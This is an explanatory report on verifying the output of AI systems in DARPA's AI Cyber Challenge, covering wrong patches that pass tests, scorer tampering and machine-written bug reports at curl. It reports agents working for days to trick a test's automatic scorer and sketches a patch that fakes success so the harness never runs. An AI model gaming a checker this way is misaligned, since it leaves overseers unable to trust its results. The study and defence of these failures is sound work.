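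Isolation matters because checking an output usually means running it. Even a PoV that is only a string of bytes can sometimes overflow a buffer and make the target run the sender's code on the machine that replays it. Patches carry a more direct risk, since the organisers compiled and ran source code that a system had written.

Common compilers let a function in a C project be marked to run before everything else. A patch could add such a function that ends the process at once and reports success. The harness would never start, so the replay would show no crash. Tests that compare the program's output with an expected answer would fail, but tests that check only whether the process reported success would pass. To prevent this, the checker has to record from outside the process what the program did, and should run each submission on a fresh machine with no network connection and no access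 to the stored results.

People also cannot assume that the checker is out of reach of the system it checks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test worked for days on ways to trick the test's automatic scorer.

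### Is checking easier than making?

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how far people can rely on checks when they cannot follow a system's reasoning. Drexler is optimistic. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that very capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent pursuing goals in the world. A translation service, for example, takes in text and finishes its task when it returns the translation. It could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but if its developers trained it for quality and efficiency, it would spend all its effort on translating. Developers could test a stable product of this kind extensively before release, and they could understand what each component of a larger system does even if they could not see how.

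A CRS resembles one of Drexler's services in that it has a fixed period to work in and a short list of permitted outputs. The finalists' systems differed a good deal internally. Trail of Bits divided the work into well-defined subtasks and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short, while Theori gave its language-model agents as much autonomy as it could. The organisers checked both systems' outputs in the same way. The resemblance is weaker for patches, because a patch stays in the software long after the system that wrote it has stopped.

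Drexler warns that, even with this approach, connected services might develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. He adds that if developers could train one undifferentiated system for a very broad range of tasks, its separate abilities might be impossible to identify and test, though he gives reasons to expect otherwise. The language models the finalists used came closer to that case than a translation service does, since one model could read code, write inputs and repair flaws. The teams supplied much of the structure around it.

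Drexler's case depends on people being able to tell whether a service has done its job. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, by the independent researcher John Wentworth, traces most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to how easy it is to verify a solution. Christiano has summarised his view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth writes that if verification is generally easy, people can delegate work to AI systems in a deep and general sense, but he doubts that it is generally easy.

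Everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, support Christiano's view. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. The code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking that the site works is quick. That is true of the features a visitor can try. But a visitor can't tell by using the site whether an outsider could read private messages, because that depends on how the site responds to every request anyone could send.

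Wentworth's counterexample, from the theory of computation, is a task that is easy to do but impossible to check in general. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, since an empty program does so, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

One reply is that the buyer can reject a program that is hard to check and ask for one that obviously stops or comes with a proof. For example, given only the product of two large primes, nobody knows a quick way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check takes one multiplication and two fast primality tests. This is Necula's arrangement, in which the producer does the hard part and the buyer checks the result. It works when the buyer can state the desired property exactly and the producer can prove it, but for most patches nobody has stated the property exactly.

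A second reply is that people could use some AI systems to find faults in the work of others. It is hard to check that a program has no flaws, because a flaw may be anywhere, but easy to confirm a particular flaw once someone has pointed it out. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that people would struggle to reliably evaluate a codebase written entirely by a language model, but could judge each possible bug much more easily if a second model pointed it out. If a person cannot follow the second model's reasoning, the model can still attack the program and show the result, which is the kind of evidence a PoV provides.

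The contests support this reply as far as confirming flaws goes. Finding a PoV could take hours of fuzzing, while replaying it took little time. Patches, however, often took longer to check than to write. Team Atlanta reports that validating one patch in a large codebase took minutes if not hours, and more than ten minutes for the web server nginx. A language model may write a patch in less time than that, so the team limited the number of its patching agents.

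A strong reply from Wentworth's side is that finding and fixing flaws one after another does not show when none are left. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge offers some evidence, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted. Together, the seven competing systems missed nine of the 63, despite strong incentives to find them and an easy way to prove them. Instability explains some of the misses, and better systems would presumably find more. But a maintainer with only the seven systems' results would not have known that those nine flaws existed.

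## How did wrong patches pass the tests?

A wrong patch that passes every check is almost as hard for a maintainer to notice as a flaw that no system reports, and a maintainer who accepts the patch also stops looking for the flaw. To measure how often wrong patches pass, Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents the 63 flaws planted for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. Coding agents are programs that let a language model read code, run tools and edit files until it finishes a task. One agent produced patches that passed every automatic check for 57 of the flaws, and the other did so for 53. Human reviewers then rejected the patches for 26 of the 57 flaws (45.6%) and 20 of the 53 (37.7%).

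### Two agents and 63 flaws

MultiRetrieval is a small agent built for security repairs. It searches a project's code by its syntax, writes a patch, checks it and tries again, with no separate step for working out the cause of the crash. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from February 2025. Their job was easier than the competing systems' because they received a working PoV and the sanitizer's report for every flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Each agent worked on each flaw three times.

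A patch passed the automatic checks if the patched project built, the PoV no longer crashed it, and the functionality tests passed. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed.

| Number of planted flaws | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No patch passed the automatic checks | 6 | 10 |
| A patch passed, but reviewers accepted none | 26 | 20 |
| Reviewers accepted at least one patch | 31 | 33 |

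The percentages appear to count flaws rather than individual patches, since 31 + 26 = 57 and 33 + 20 = 53. If so, a flaw for which an agent wrote one good patch and two bad ones would count as solved, and the share of patches that were wrong may differ from the published figures.

MultiRetrieval repaired 90% of the flaws and Claude Code 84% according to the automatic checks alone, but the review lowered these figures to 49% and 52%. Claude Code was ahead after the review, though only by two flaws, which could easily be chance.

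The model fees for the whole experiment were about $341, while the review took two person-weeks. If those were forty-hour weeks, the reviewers spent about 44 minutes on each combination of agent and flaw that had a passing patch.

Several of the authors had a stake in the contest. The lead author and some others belong to Team Atlanta, which won, and MultiRetrieval is one of the agents in that team's system. Other authors built Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, or work for Kudu Dynamics, which helped run the contest. They had no obvious reason to make MultiRetrieval look worse than it was, but they did have some interest in weak reference agents, which make the finalists look stronger by comparison. The authors plan to publish their data once DARPA's release schedule allows, and until then outsiders cannot check the reviewers' verdicts.

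### Stopping the crash without removing its cause

Four of the planted flaws, three in the PDF library pdfbox and one in poi, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, made a program run for a very long time or forever. The agents often responded by limiting the number of times a loop could repeat. This made-up function shows why such a patch passes:

```c
long count_records(const uint8_t *file, size_t size) {
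    long n = 0;
    size_t pos = 0;
    while (pos < size) {
        n++;
        pos += file[pos];
    }
    return n;
}
```

Each record in the file begins with a byte that gives the record's length, which the loop uses to step to the next record. If this byte is zero, `pos` never changes and the loop never ends, so a single zero byte is enough for a PoV.

An agent could add this line after `n++`:

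```c
        if (n == 1000) break;
```

The loop now stops, the replay finishes almost at once, and a test with a file of ten records still gives ten. But the function reports that the one-byte PoV contains 1,000 records, and it also reports 1,000 for a valid file that contains 1,500. Raising the limit to a billion would probably spare every real file, but then each bad file would keep the program busy for a second or two. The correct repair checks for the cause:

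```c
        if (file[pos] == 0) return -1;
```

The two agents and the seven finalists produced no correct patches for any of the four flaws. A timeout gives an agent little information about where to look.

Agents also patched the crash instead of its cause when the two were far apart in the code. A parser may miscalculate a size in one function and crash in another, several calls later. An agent that adds a check where the crash happens stops the PoV from crashing the program but leaves the wrong size in place for any other code that uses it.

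### Repairing part of the flaw

Another planted flaw in pdfbox concerned XML, a text format that can appear inside PDF files. An XML document may define an entity, a name that the parser replaces with other content, and the content may come from a file or a network address:

```xml
<!DOCTYPE note [ <!ENTITY x SYSTEM "file:///etc/passwd"> ]>
<note>&x;</note>
```

A parser with unsafe settings replaces `&x;` with the contents of a file on the server, and the program may then show those contents to whoever sent the document. Java's XML parsers have several settings that control this, because a document can pull in outside content in several ways. One of the rejected patches tightened these settings but missed an important one.

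A patch might disable general entities, which the PoV above uses, but not parameter entities, which work only inside the DOCTYPE line. The PoV would no longer read anything, but an attacker could rewrite it with a parameter entity and still make the server fetch a file or a network address. Replaying the original PoV tests only the route it uses, so it can't show that the other route is open.

A similar problem arose with pointers to released memory in systemd and the image library libexif. In both projects, the fault was in a shared function for handling memory, but some patches cleared the stale pointer in the code that called the function without fixing the function itself. Such a patch repairs the place that the PoV reached, but any other code that calls the function can still go wrong.

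In the networking library mongoose, the agents patched the wrong copy of the code. The project combines its source files into one large file for compiling, and markers in that file make the compiler attribute each line to its original file. The sanitizer's reports therefore named the original files, and the agents repaired those instead of the combined one. This affected three planted flaws, and for at least two of them a finalist wrote a correct patch.

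### Changing what the program does

The image library libavif had a planted flaw that made it read past the end of a buffer. Images in the AVIF format often store a brightness value for every pixel but a colour value for only every second pixel in each direction. When the library converts such an image to red, green and blue values, it fills in the missing colours by blending neighbouring samples.

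A pixel at the edge of the picture has no neighbour on one side, so a patch that prevents the forbidden read must supply something in its place. Suppose the nearest colour sample is 200 and the formula takes three quarters of it and one quarter of the next sample. If the patch reuses the last sample for the missing one, the result is

¾ × 200 + ¼ × 200 = 200.

If it uses zero, the result is 150, and the picture gets a strip of wrong colour along its edge. These figures are only an illustration, but one of the rejected patches did produce incorrect edge colours because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels. The program did not crash and the functionality tests did not cover the edge colours, so only a reader who understood the conversion could notice the mistake.

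A rejected patch for commons-compress, a Java library that unpacks archives, had a less visible effect. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker can include a link that leads out of the folder where the archive is being unpacked, followed by a file that is written outside the folder through that link. A correct patch should check where each link leads and reject any that lead outside.

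The agent's patch instead rewrote relative links as absolute ones. For example, an archive might contain a folder `v2` and a link `latest` that points to it. The original library creates a link that points to `v2`. If someone unpacks the archive in `/tmp/unpack`, the patched library creates a link that points to `/tmp/unpack/v2`. A test that opens `latest` straight after unpacking finds the right files. If the user then moves everything to `/srv/site`, the original link still works, but the rewritten one breaks because it still points to `/tmp/unpack/v2`.

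Zhang and colleagues list ten planted flaws for which agents wrote patches that changed a program's behaviour in ways the tests did not cover. Four of the flaws are in Wireshark.

### Adding a new fault

The agents made three kinds of mistake in patching the planted systemd flaw, which caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. Some patches suppressed the crash, some cleared the pointer in the wrong place, and one caused a memory leak by removing a call to `mfree`, systemd's function for releasing memory.

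The made-up function `log_name`, used earlier to explain the crash, can show how a leak gets through. Its last two lines copied a name and then released the copy while `last` still pointed to it:

```c
    last = strdup(name);
    free(last);
```

Deleting the second line stops the crash, because `last` now points to memory that the program still holds. But whenever a new name arrives, the function stores a new copy and never releases the old one. At 32 bytes a copy and 100 name changes a second, the program would lose about 276 megabytes a day. The correct repair swaps the two lines, so the function releases the old copy before it makes a new one.

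AddressSanitizer comes with a leak detector on Linux, but replaying the PoV would not trigger it, even over the organisers' 100 runs. The PoV sends the same name every time. The first run stores a copy, and every later run returns early because the name has not changed. At the end, `last` still points to the only copy, so the detector does not count it as a leak. An input with two different names would reveal the fault.

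In shadowsocks-libev, one patch for an overflow added an extra `break`, the C statement that exits a loop or a `switch` statement, so part of the code that handles character encoding could never run.

### Not knowing the project

Some repairs depend on facts that are not visible in the code near the crash. Wireshark displays network packets, and the length stated in a packet can be greater than its real length. The function `tvb_reported_length` returns the stated length, which the sender controls, while `tvb_captured_length` returns the number of bytes that Wireshark actually has.

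One planted flaw used a packet's claimed length to size an operation on a buffer, and many patches kept using that length. For example, a patch could reject any copy longer than the value returned by `tvb_reported_length`. This check looks sensible to a reader who does not know that the function returns the claimed length. It would stop a PoV whose copy is longer than its packet's claimed length, but an attacker could get past it by claiming a longer packet.

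A second planted flaw in Wireshark involved a protocol for industrial cameras. The cameras store basic information about themselves at fixed, standard addresses so that other devices can discover them. Writing a correct patch required knowing how Wireshark tracks those addresses.

### How newer agents did

The model in this experiment was a year old when the study came out. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a repeat on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of agent and model, all current in February 2026. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws correctly, and reviewers rejected about 20% of its patches that had passed the tests. The weakest repaired about 36, with about 40% rejected. In the earlier experiment, Claude Code repaired 33, with 37.7% rejected.

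The improvement may be larger than measured, because each new combination had only one run, while the earlier figures pooled three. With only one run each, small differences between combinations could also be due to chance. Vendors have released stronger models since, so the current rejection rate may be lower than 20%.

The choice of model mattered more than the agent built around it. The clearest jump came between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while running the same model in a different agent usually changed the result by only a few patches.

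Team Atlanta read all 630 patches by hand and had a second person check 456 of them. They rejected 145, spread over 34 of the 63 flaws, and sorted them by what was wrong:

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak, or left one out | 28 |
| Used a function or type with the wrong guarantees | 15 |
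| Chose the wrong way to close this kind of hole | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

The numbers add up to 155 because some patches had more than one fault. In the largest group, a typical patch added a correct check for a missing value but then returned from the function too early, skipping work the rest of the program needed.

The Wireshark length function accounts for part of the fourth row. The fifth row includes patches for Log4j2, a Java logging library. The planted flaw was a variant of one that let text in a log message make the server look up an object at an address the attacker had chosen. Many agents limited lookups to a list of approved protocols, but the reviewers held that the only correct repair was to disable lookups entirely.

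The four disputed patches show that whether a patch counts as correct depends partly on the reviewer. Someone who relies on lookups in Log4j2 might also object to losing them, even if most security engineers would side with the reviewers. But the disputed patches are under 3% of those rejected, too few to explain much of the error rate.

### An old problem in program repair

Automated repair tools produced patches like these long before language models did. In the 2010s, many of these tools made large numbers of small edits to a faulty program, ran its tests after each one, and kept any version that passed. Researchers came to call the result "overfitting", a term from statistics for a model that fits its sample closely but predicts new cases badly. An overfitted patch passes the tests used to find it but gives wrong results on other inputs.

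In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined patches that three such tools had reported as successes. The overwhelming majority were wrong, most amounted to deleting part of the program, and some introduced security holes. The team also wrote a tool that could only delete functionality, and it did at least as well as the other three.

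Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, used two independent sets of tests for the same beginner-written programs. They gave the repair tools one set and used the other to judge the patches. Patches that passed the first set often failed tests in the second. DARPA withheld tests from the competing systems with the same risk in mind.

Language-model agents read the code and the crash report, and usually write a patch that a programmer might have written. But they still use the checks to decide when to stop. Both reference agents could revise a patch that failed. In Team Atlanta's repeat, the agents received the error output after each failure and could make up to three attempts.

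Suppose, for example, that each attempt has a 40% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being wrong but passing the checks, and a 40% chance of failing them, regardless of earlier attempts. The agent stops at the first patch that passes.

| Outcome | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 40% | 62.4% |
| Wrong patch that passes | 20% | 31.2% |
| No patch | 40% | 6.4% |

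Retrying replaces some failed patches with correct ones and others with wrong ones that pass the tests, in the same proportion as before, so a third of the passing patches are wrong in both columns. The error output could help an agent find the right repair on its next attempt, but it could also push the agent towards a patch that only satisfies the failed check, which is how the older tools overfit.

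More attempts help only if someone can pick out a correct patch afterwards, and the automatic checks are not always enough for that. For the XML flaw in pdfbox and one of the overflows in shadowsocks-libev, the agents produced both correct and wrong patches that passed every check.

The agents did best when the crash report indicated the repair. Most of their correct patches were textbook fixes, such as a length check before a copy, a test for a missing value, or safer settings for an XML parser. In a few cases the organisers had planted an obvious back door, marked with the word "flag", and the agent only had to delete it. The error rates would therefore probably be higher on a set of flaws with fewer textbook cases.

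### What the finalists' accuracy figures measure

The seven finalists faced a harder test than the two agents, because the organisers also replayed rivals' PoVs against each patch. The table combines the share of accurate patches that Zhang and colleagues report for each system with their appendix's description of how each system prepared its patches. The number of accurate patches is calculated from the published percentages.

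| System | Patches counted | Accurate | Share | Removed overlapping patches before submission | Sent patches without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | Yes | No |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | Yes | No |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | Yes | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | No | Yes |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | No | Yes |
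| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | No | Yes |

DARPA's rules counted duplicates, patches that failed to build and patches for unproved flaws as inaccurate, along with wrong repairs. Theori's 31.7% accuracy therefore does not mean that two thirds of its repairs were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues note that their counts leave out duplicates. They attribute the low shares of Theori and Fuzzing Brain largely to surplus patches, so they probably mean duplicate PoVs, which never affected accuracy.

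The table fits that explanation, since all four systems that worked out a smallest set of patches before submitting scored 75% or more, and the other three scored a third or less. However, those three were also the only systems that submitted patches without a PoV, which are more likely to be wrong. Because the seven systems divide the same way on both practices, the table can't show how much each practice contributed. Team Atlanta does credit Theori with three correct patches that had no PoV, which Theori wrote from reading the code alone.

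Shellphish's perfect record covers only eleven patches. If each had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all eleven would still be right about 9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result partly to strict filtering, which included five minutes of fuzzing on each patched program, and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch.

At most 16% of Team Atlanta's patches were wrong, a figure that counts all six inaccurate patches as wrong repairs. MultiRetrieval, one of the team's own agents, produced wrong patches for 45.6% of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues conclude from figures like these that the finalists' rates of wrong patches were mostly lower than those of the two reference agents. Part of the gap probably comes from the extra checks the finalists ran before submitting, such as testing a patch against many PoVs.

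The comparison is uneven, though, because the two agents had to attempt all 63 flaws, while Team Atlanta's system wrote patches only for flaws it had first triggered. Those flaws were probably easier to repair, because the system had a crash report to work from.

Comparing the results flaw by flaw avoids some of these problems. Together the finalists repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws, including 16 that neither agent had repaired in any of its runs. Those 16 included the libexif flaw and the systemd flaw that had led the agents into three kinds of mistake. The finalists failed to repair nine flaws that at least one of the agents had repaired. For one of these, in Wireshark, building the program took up most of the thirty minutes that Team Atlanta's system allowed for each flaw.

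On poi, however, none of the finalists produced a patch that the organisers accepted, though several proved flaws among the seven planted there. The two reference agents, which started with a PoV for each of the seven, repaired three.

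## How did false reports get through?

A wrong patch can pass because no test covers the behaviour it breaks. A flaw report can be wrong in four ways, and a replay exposes only one. The table gives an example of each for `read_name`, the function that copies a name of up to 255 letters into a sixteen-byte buffer.

| What is wrong with the report | Example | Result of a replay |
|---|---|---|
| The proof does not reproduce | An input with a sixteen-letter name, which fits the buffer | No crash |
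| The crash is real, but no outsider can cause it or gain from it | A test program that calls the function without any message | A crash |
| Someone has already reported the flaw | Seventeen letter As, sent after a hundred letter As | A crash |
| The warning has no proof | A sentence stating that `register_name` overflows too | Nothing to run |

### Failed proofs and repeated ones

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted 241 PoVs, not counting duplicates, and about 203 of them were accurate, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues. Theori had the lowest accuracy, at 61.8%, and submitted more than half of the inaccurate PoVs. Fuzzing Brain had the next lowest, at 80.0%. The other five teams were all above 90%, and all 43 of Team Atlanta's PoVs were accurate.

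These failures cost the organisers almost nothing, because a server replayed each input and the accuracy multiplier penalised the sender.

Fuzzers themselves produce some false crashes, so the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug had its system replay every crash before submitting it. According to *Two-year Recap*, replay could not keep up with the fuzzers in the first practice round, and the team had to speed it up. Each replay takes little compute, but a large fuzzing system can generate crashes faster than they can be replayed.

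Lacrosse produced 1,200 or more PoVs for a single flaw because the machine running its task scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues report that Lacrosse produced nothing else after that. A maintainer who spent five minutes on each PoV would have needed about 100 hours.

Merging duplicates automatically can hide real flaws, as it did in shadowsocks-libev. In a practice round, two other methods, one of them a language-model agent, merged unrelated crashes. 42-b3yond-6ug then went back to comparing only crash location and error type, and accepted that some duplicates would remain.

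### Thirteen warnings to judge

The organisers also sent the systems 13 SARIF reports, each a warning that named a suspected flaw and its location. Eight were valid and five were not. A system could mark a report correct or incorrect, or leave it unanswered. It could also change its answer, but doing so counted against it on time and accuracy.

| System | How it judged a warning | Accuracy | Points |
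|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Asked a language model, and looked for a matching PoV if the model was unsure | 76.9% | 9.7 |
| Shellphish | Asked a language model | 69.2% | 8.5 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Looked for a matching PoV, then asked a language model | 87.5% or 100% | 6.2 |
| Team Atlanta | Looked for a matching PoV | 75.0% | 6.0 |
| Theori | Looked for a match in its own list of suspected flaws | 62.5% | 4.9 |
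| Trail of Bits | Looked for a matching PoV | 100% | 1.0 |
| Lacrosse | Would have asked a language model, but sent no answers | none | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues give both figures for Fuzzing Brain, 100% in their discussion and 87.5% in their appendix.

Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits answered a report only when one of their PoVs matched the reported location, so they could confirm reports but not reject them. Fuzzing Brain had the same limit because it submitted its language model's assessment only when the model classified a report as correct. None of the three could therefore earn a point on the five invalid reports. Trail of Bits, whose system stalled early, answered only one report in the final.

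A system can also mistake a real crash for proof of a false warning. Team Atlanta matched PoVs to two of the invalid reports. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how, but comparing locations allows this kind of mistake. Suppose a report wrongly warns that `read_name` frees the same memory twice. The eighteen-byte PoV crashes in that function, so the locations match, even though the PoV proves a different bug, the overflow.

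The two systems that relied on a language model's judgement answered all 13 reports and earned the most points for this task. 42-b3yond-6ug got 10 right and Shellphish got 9, not much better than the 8 a system would have got by calling every report correct. Coin tosses would get at least 10 right about 5% of the time, and at least 9 about 13% of the time. Thirteen reports are too few to show how well language models judge warnings.

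Theori's system answered "incorrect" whenever it found no match, and changed its answer if evidence turned up later. Its accuracy was 62.5%, about what it would have scored by answering "correct" every time.

### Why a missing crash does not refute a warning

To show that a warning is false, someone has to show that no input triggers the flaw. A failed search for such an input does not prove this, but it is stronger evidence if the search usually finds flaws that do exist.

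After the contest, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary fuzzing to trigger 34 planted flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats and many flaws were endless loops or memory exhaustion. In the contest's proportions, 13 warnings would include 8 valid and 5 invalid ones, and this example assumes that fuzzing finds the valid ones at these rates.

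| | C | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Valid warnings that fuzzing proves | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Valid warnings left without a proof | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| Invalid warnings | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of unproved warnings that are valid | 29% | 57% |

In Java, a maintainer who dismissed every unproved warning would be wrong more often than right.

Neither fuzzing nor any finalist triggered two of the flaws planted in curl, because an input had to pass through several cryptographic steps to reach them. One of the two involved AES, a standard encryption method. A small random change to an encrypted message turns part of the decrypted text into noise, so a fuzzer gets no sign that it is getting closer. Language models can follow such steps in principle, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models' errors accumulated from one step to the next. A programmer reading the code could still have seen the faulty line and correctly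 reported it.

A person or a language model can reliably reject a warning only with an argument that covers every input, such as one based on reading every caller of `read_name`. A replay cannot confirm such an argument.

### Machine-written reports at curl

Maintainers of real projects face all four kinds of failure at once, and senders lose no points for them. The file-transfer tool curl is the best-documented case, because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the figures. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that by May 2026 the project was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024.

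From April 2019 curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a company that hosts such "bug bounty" programmes. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports up to October 2024. Of these, 73 described vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs and 311 described neither. In 2025 curl received more reports, many of them invented by language models, and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%. In January 2026 seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, none of the 20 reports in the first weeks of that year described a vulnerability. Some described real bugs, and dealing with them all took a long time.

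The project first tried to deter careless reporters in three ways, according to LWN, a news site about free software. It asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned person could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Stenberg then ended the rewards on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. He suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but it cannot be the whole explanation. According to HackerOne's figures, comparable programmes that also paid, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in bad reports. Stenberg left open why curl had suffered more.

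Reports dropped sharply for a few weeks, then rose again from March. By April the invented ones had largely stopped, according to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The end of the rewards probably explains only part of this improvement. The blog also reports that a poll on the social network Mastodon found the same shift to plentiful, better reports at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django. Better language models would explain why so many projects saw the change at once.

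The number of reports without a vulnerability did not fall. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and confirmed 5. In the same period of 2026, it would have received 200 reports at twice the rate and confirmed 30, or 15%. Reports without a vulnerability would have risen from 95 to 170.

### Real bugs that threaten nobody

Many of those 170 reports are correct about the program's behaviour and wrong about its importance. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Each came with a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the problem. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

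| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The repair proposed in the completely wrong finding would have created the vulnerability reported in the finding. To judge whether the behavior shown by a reproducer is a vulnerability, a reader still has to know what the program should do.

A crash can also depend on a caller that does not exist. This reproducer for `read_name` fails on every run:

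```c
int main(void) {
    return read_name(NULL, 18);
}
```

`NULL` is an address that points to nothing, so the function crashes when it tries to read the first byte of the message. AddressSanitizer reports the error, and anyone can confirm it. But an outsider controls only the contents of a message, and cannot make the real program pass `NULL` to the function.

The maintainer of a single program can check all the callers, but curl is also a library, libcurl, which thousands of other programs use in ways its developers never see. It has 312 options for setting up a transfer, which makes 48,516 possible pairs, without counting differences in order or protocol. Stenberg writes that language models now find faulty combinations that nobody is likely to use. Other combinations fail every time, so any developer who tried them would notice at once. He has begun to classify fewer of these as vulnerabilities,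 so the count of five is probably lower than it would otherwise have been.

Even the people who know the code best find it hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. In April the curl team confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as a bug (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*). In June an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues, of which the project had confirmed one as a vulnerability by June 12 (Stenberg, 2026, *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

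DARPA avoided this problem by defining a vulnerability as a crash that a harness can reach, so the contest produced no figures on how many of its crashes would matter to users.

### What requiring a reproducer would change

curl's deterrents acted on reporters' motives and identities. A rule that every report must include a working reproducer would act on the evidence instead. The OSS-Scanner findings suggest what such a rule could achieve, because all of them met it. Only 4 of the 45 described no bug at all, or 9%, compared with 65% of the reports curl received up to October 2024. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, a lower share than among curl's other reports in 2026. The batch came from one company's tools, and the project had just raised its standard for a vulnerability, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that the rule would filter out inventions and leave most of the ordinary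 bugs that people report as vulnerabilities.

A good reproducer can save days of argument over a serious flaw. In September a researcher at Anthropic reported a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine, and supplied a complete environment for reproducing it. The curl team confirmed it within hours.

But after confirming a flaw, Stenberg notes, maintainers still have to judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. A reproducer helps little with most of this. It also doesn't shorten the report, and machine-written reports now run to hundreds of lines. Stenberg would like reports to open with a brief paragraph written by a person.

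Requiring a reproducer would burden honest reporters less than it once did. According to Stenberg, writing one used to be complicated and now takes "just a prompt or two". The requirement would mainly burden people who spot a mistake by reading the code but cannot trigger it, as with the cryptographic flaws planted in curl. A project could reduce this burden by accepting such reports as ordinary bugs, which need no proof of an attack.

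Other ways of limiting reports also turn away honest people. Several people suggested that curl charge a small fee per report. Stenberg declined, partly because international payments and refunds would create work and partly because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

In July 2026 the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers recovered and their paying customers noticed no difference, but anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait to report it. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) described the backlog in early October, which included the memory error. Stenberg had expected more duplicate reports than usual when the pause ended, since several people could have found the same flaw in the meantime.

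Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked reporters to publish flaws of low or medium severity in its open bug tracker instead of sending them privately. Anyone can now help assess a claim or check a repair. Reporters can also see what others have found, which may prevent some duplicates. However, attackers can read about a flaw before a release repairs it, which puts curl's users at risk. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws and keeps the private channel for serious ones.

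## Which further checks catch more wrong patches?

Replaying one PoV and running a project's tests let many wrong patches through. In Team Atlanta's 2026 experiment, reviewers rejected 20 to 40% of the patches that had passed both. Several further checks detect different mistakes, as the table shows for four faulty repairs of `read_name`, the function with the sixteen-byte buffer. All four repairs stop the eighteen-byte PoV and accept "Alice". The test in the last column comes from the developer who wrote the one-line patch. It sends a seventeen-letter name and expects -1.

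| Faulty repair | Replay a rival's hundred As | Fuzz the patched program | Compare its answers with the original's on harmless inputs | Run the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the buffer to 64 bytes | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Use `>=`, which refuses sixteen-letter names | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Let long names through if they begin with `q7Zx` | Accepts | Probably rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
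| Cut long names to sixteen letters | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The last three repairs each fail only one check, so no single check could replace the other three. The repair that truncates long names is wrong only if the developer wanted them rejected, and the test records that choice.

### More inputs that crash the program

Replaying extra PoVs takes little compute once they exist, and most finalists did it before submitting a patch. A maintainer usually starts with a single PoV and has to generate the others. For *PatchBench*, a set of 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) generated extra PoVs by running two fuzzers for ten minutes each. A directed fuzzer followed the original PoV's path through the program and left it at different points. An ordinary fuzzer then explored the program from a small set of starting inputs. The directed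 fuzzer added a median of 33 new PoVs per flaw, and the ordinary one added 4. A short run of ordinary fuzzing may therefore add little to a replay.

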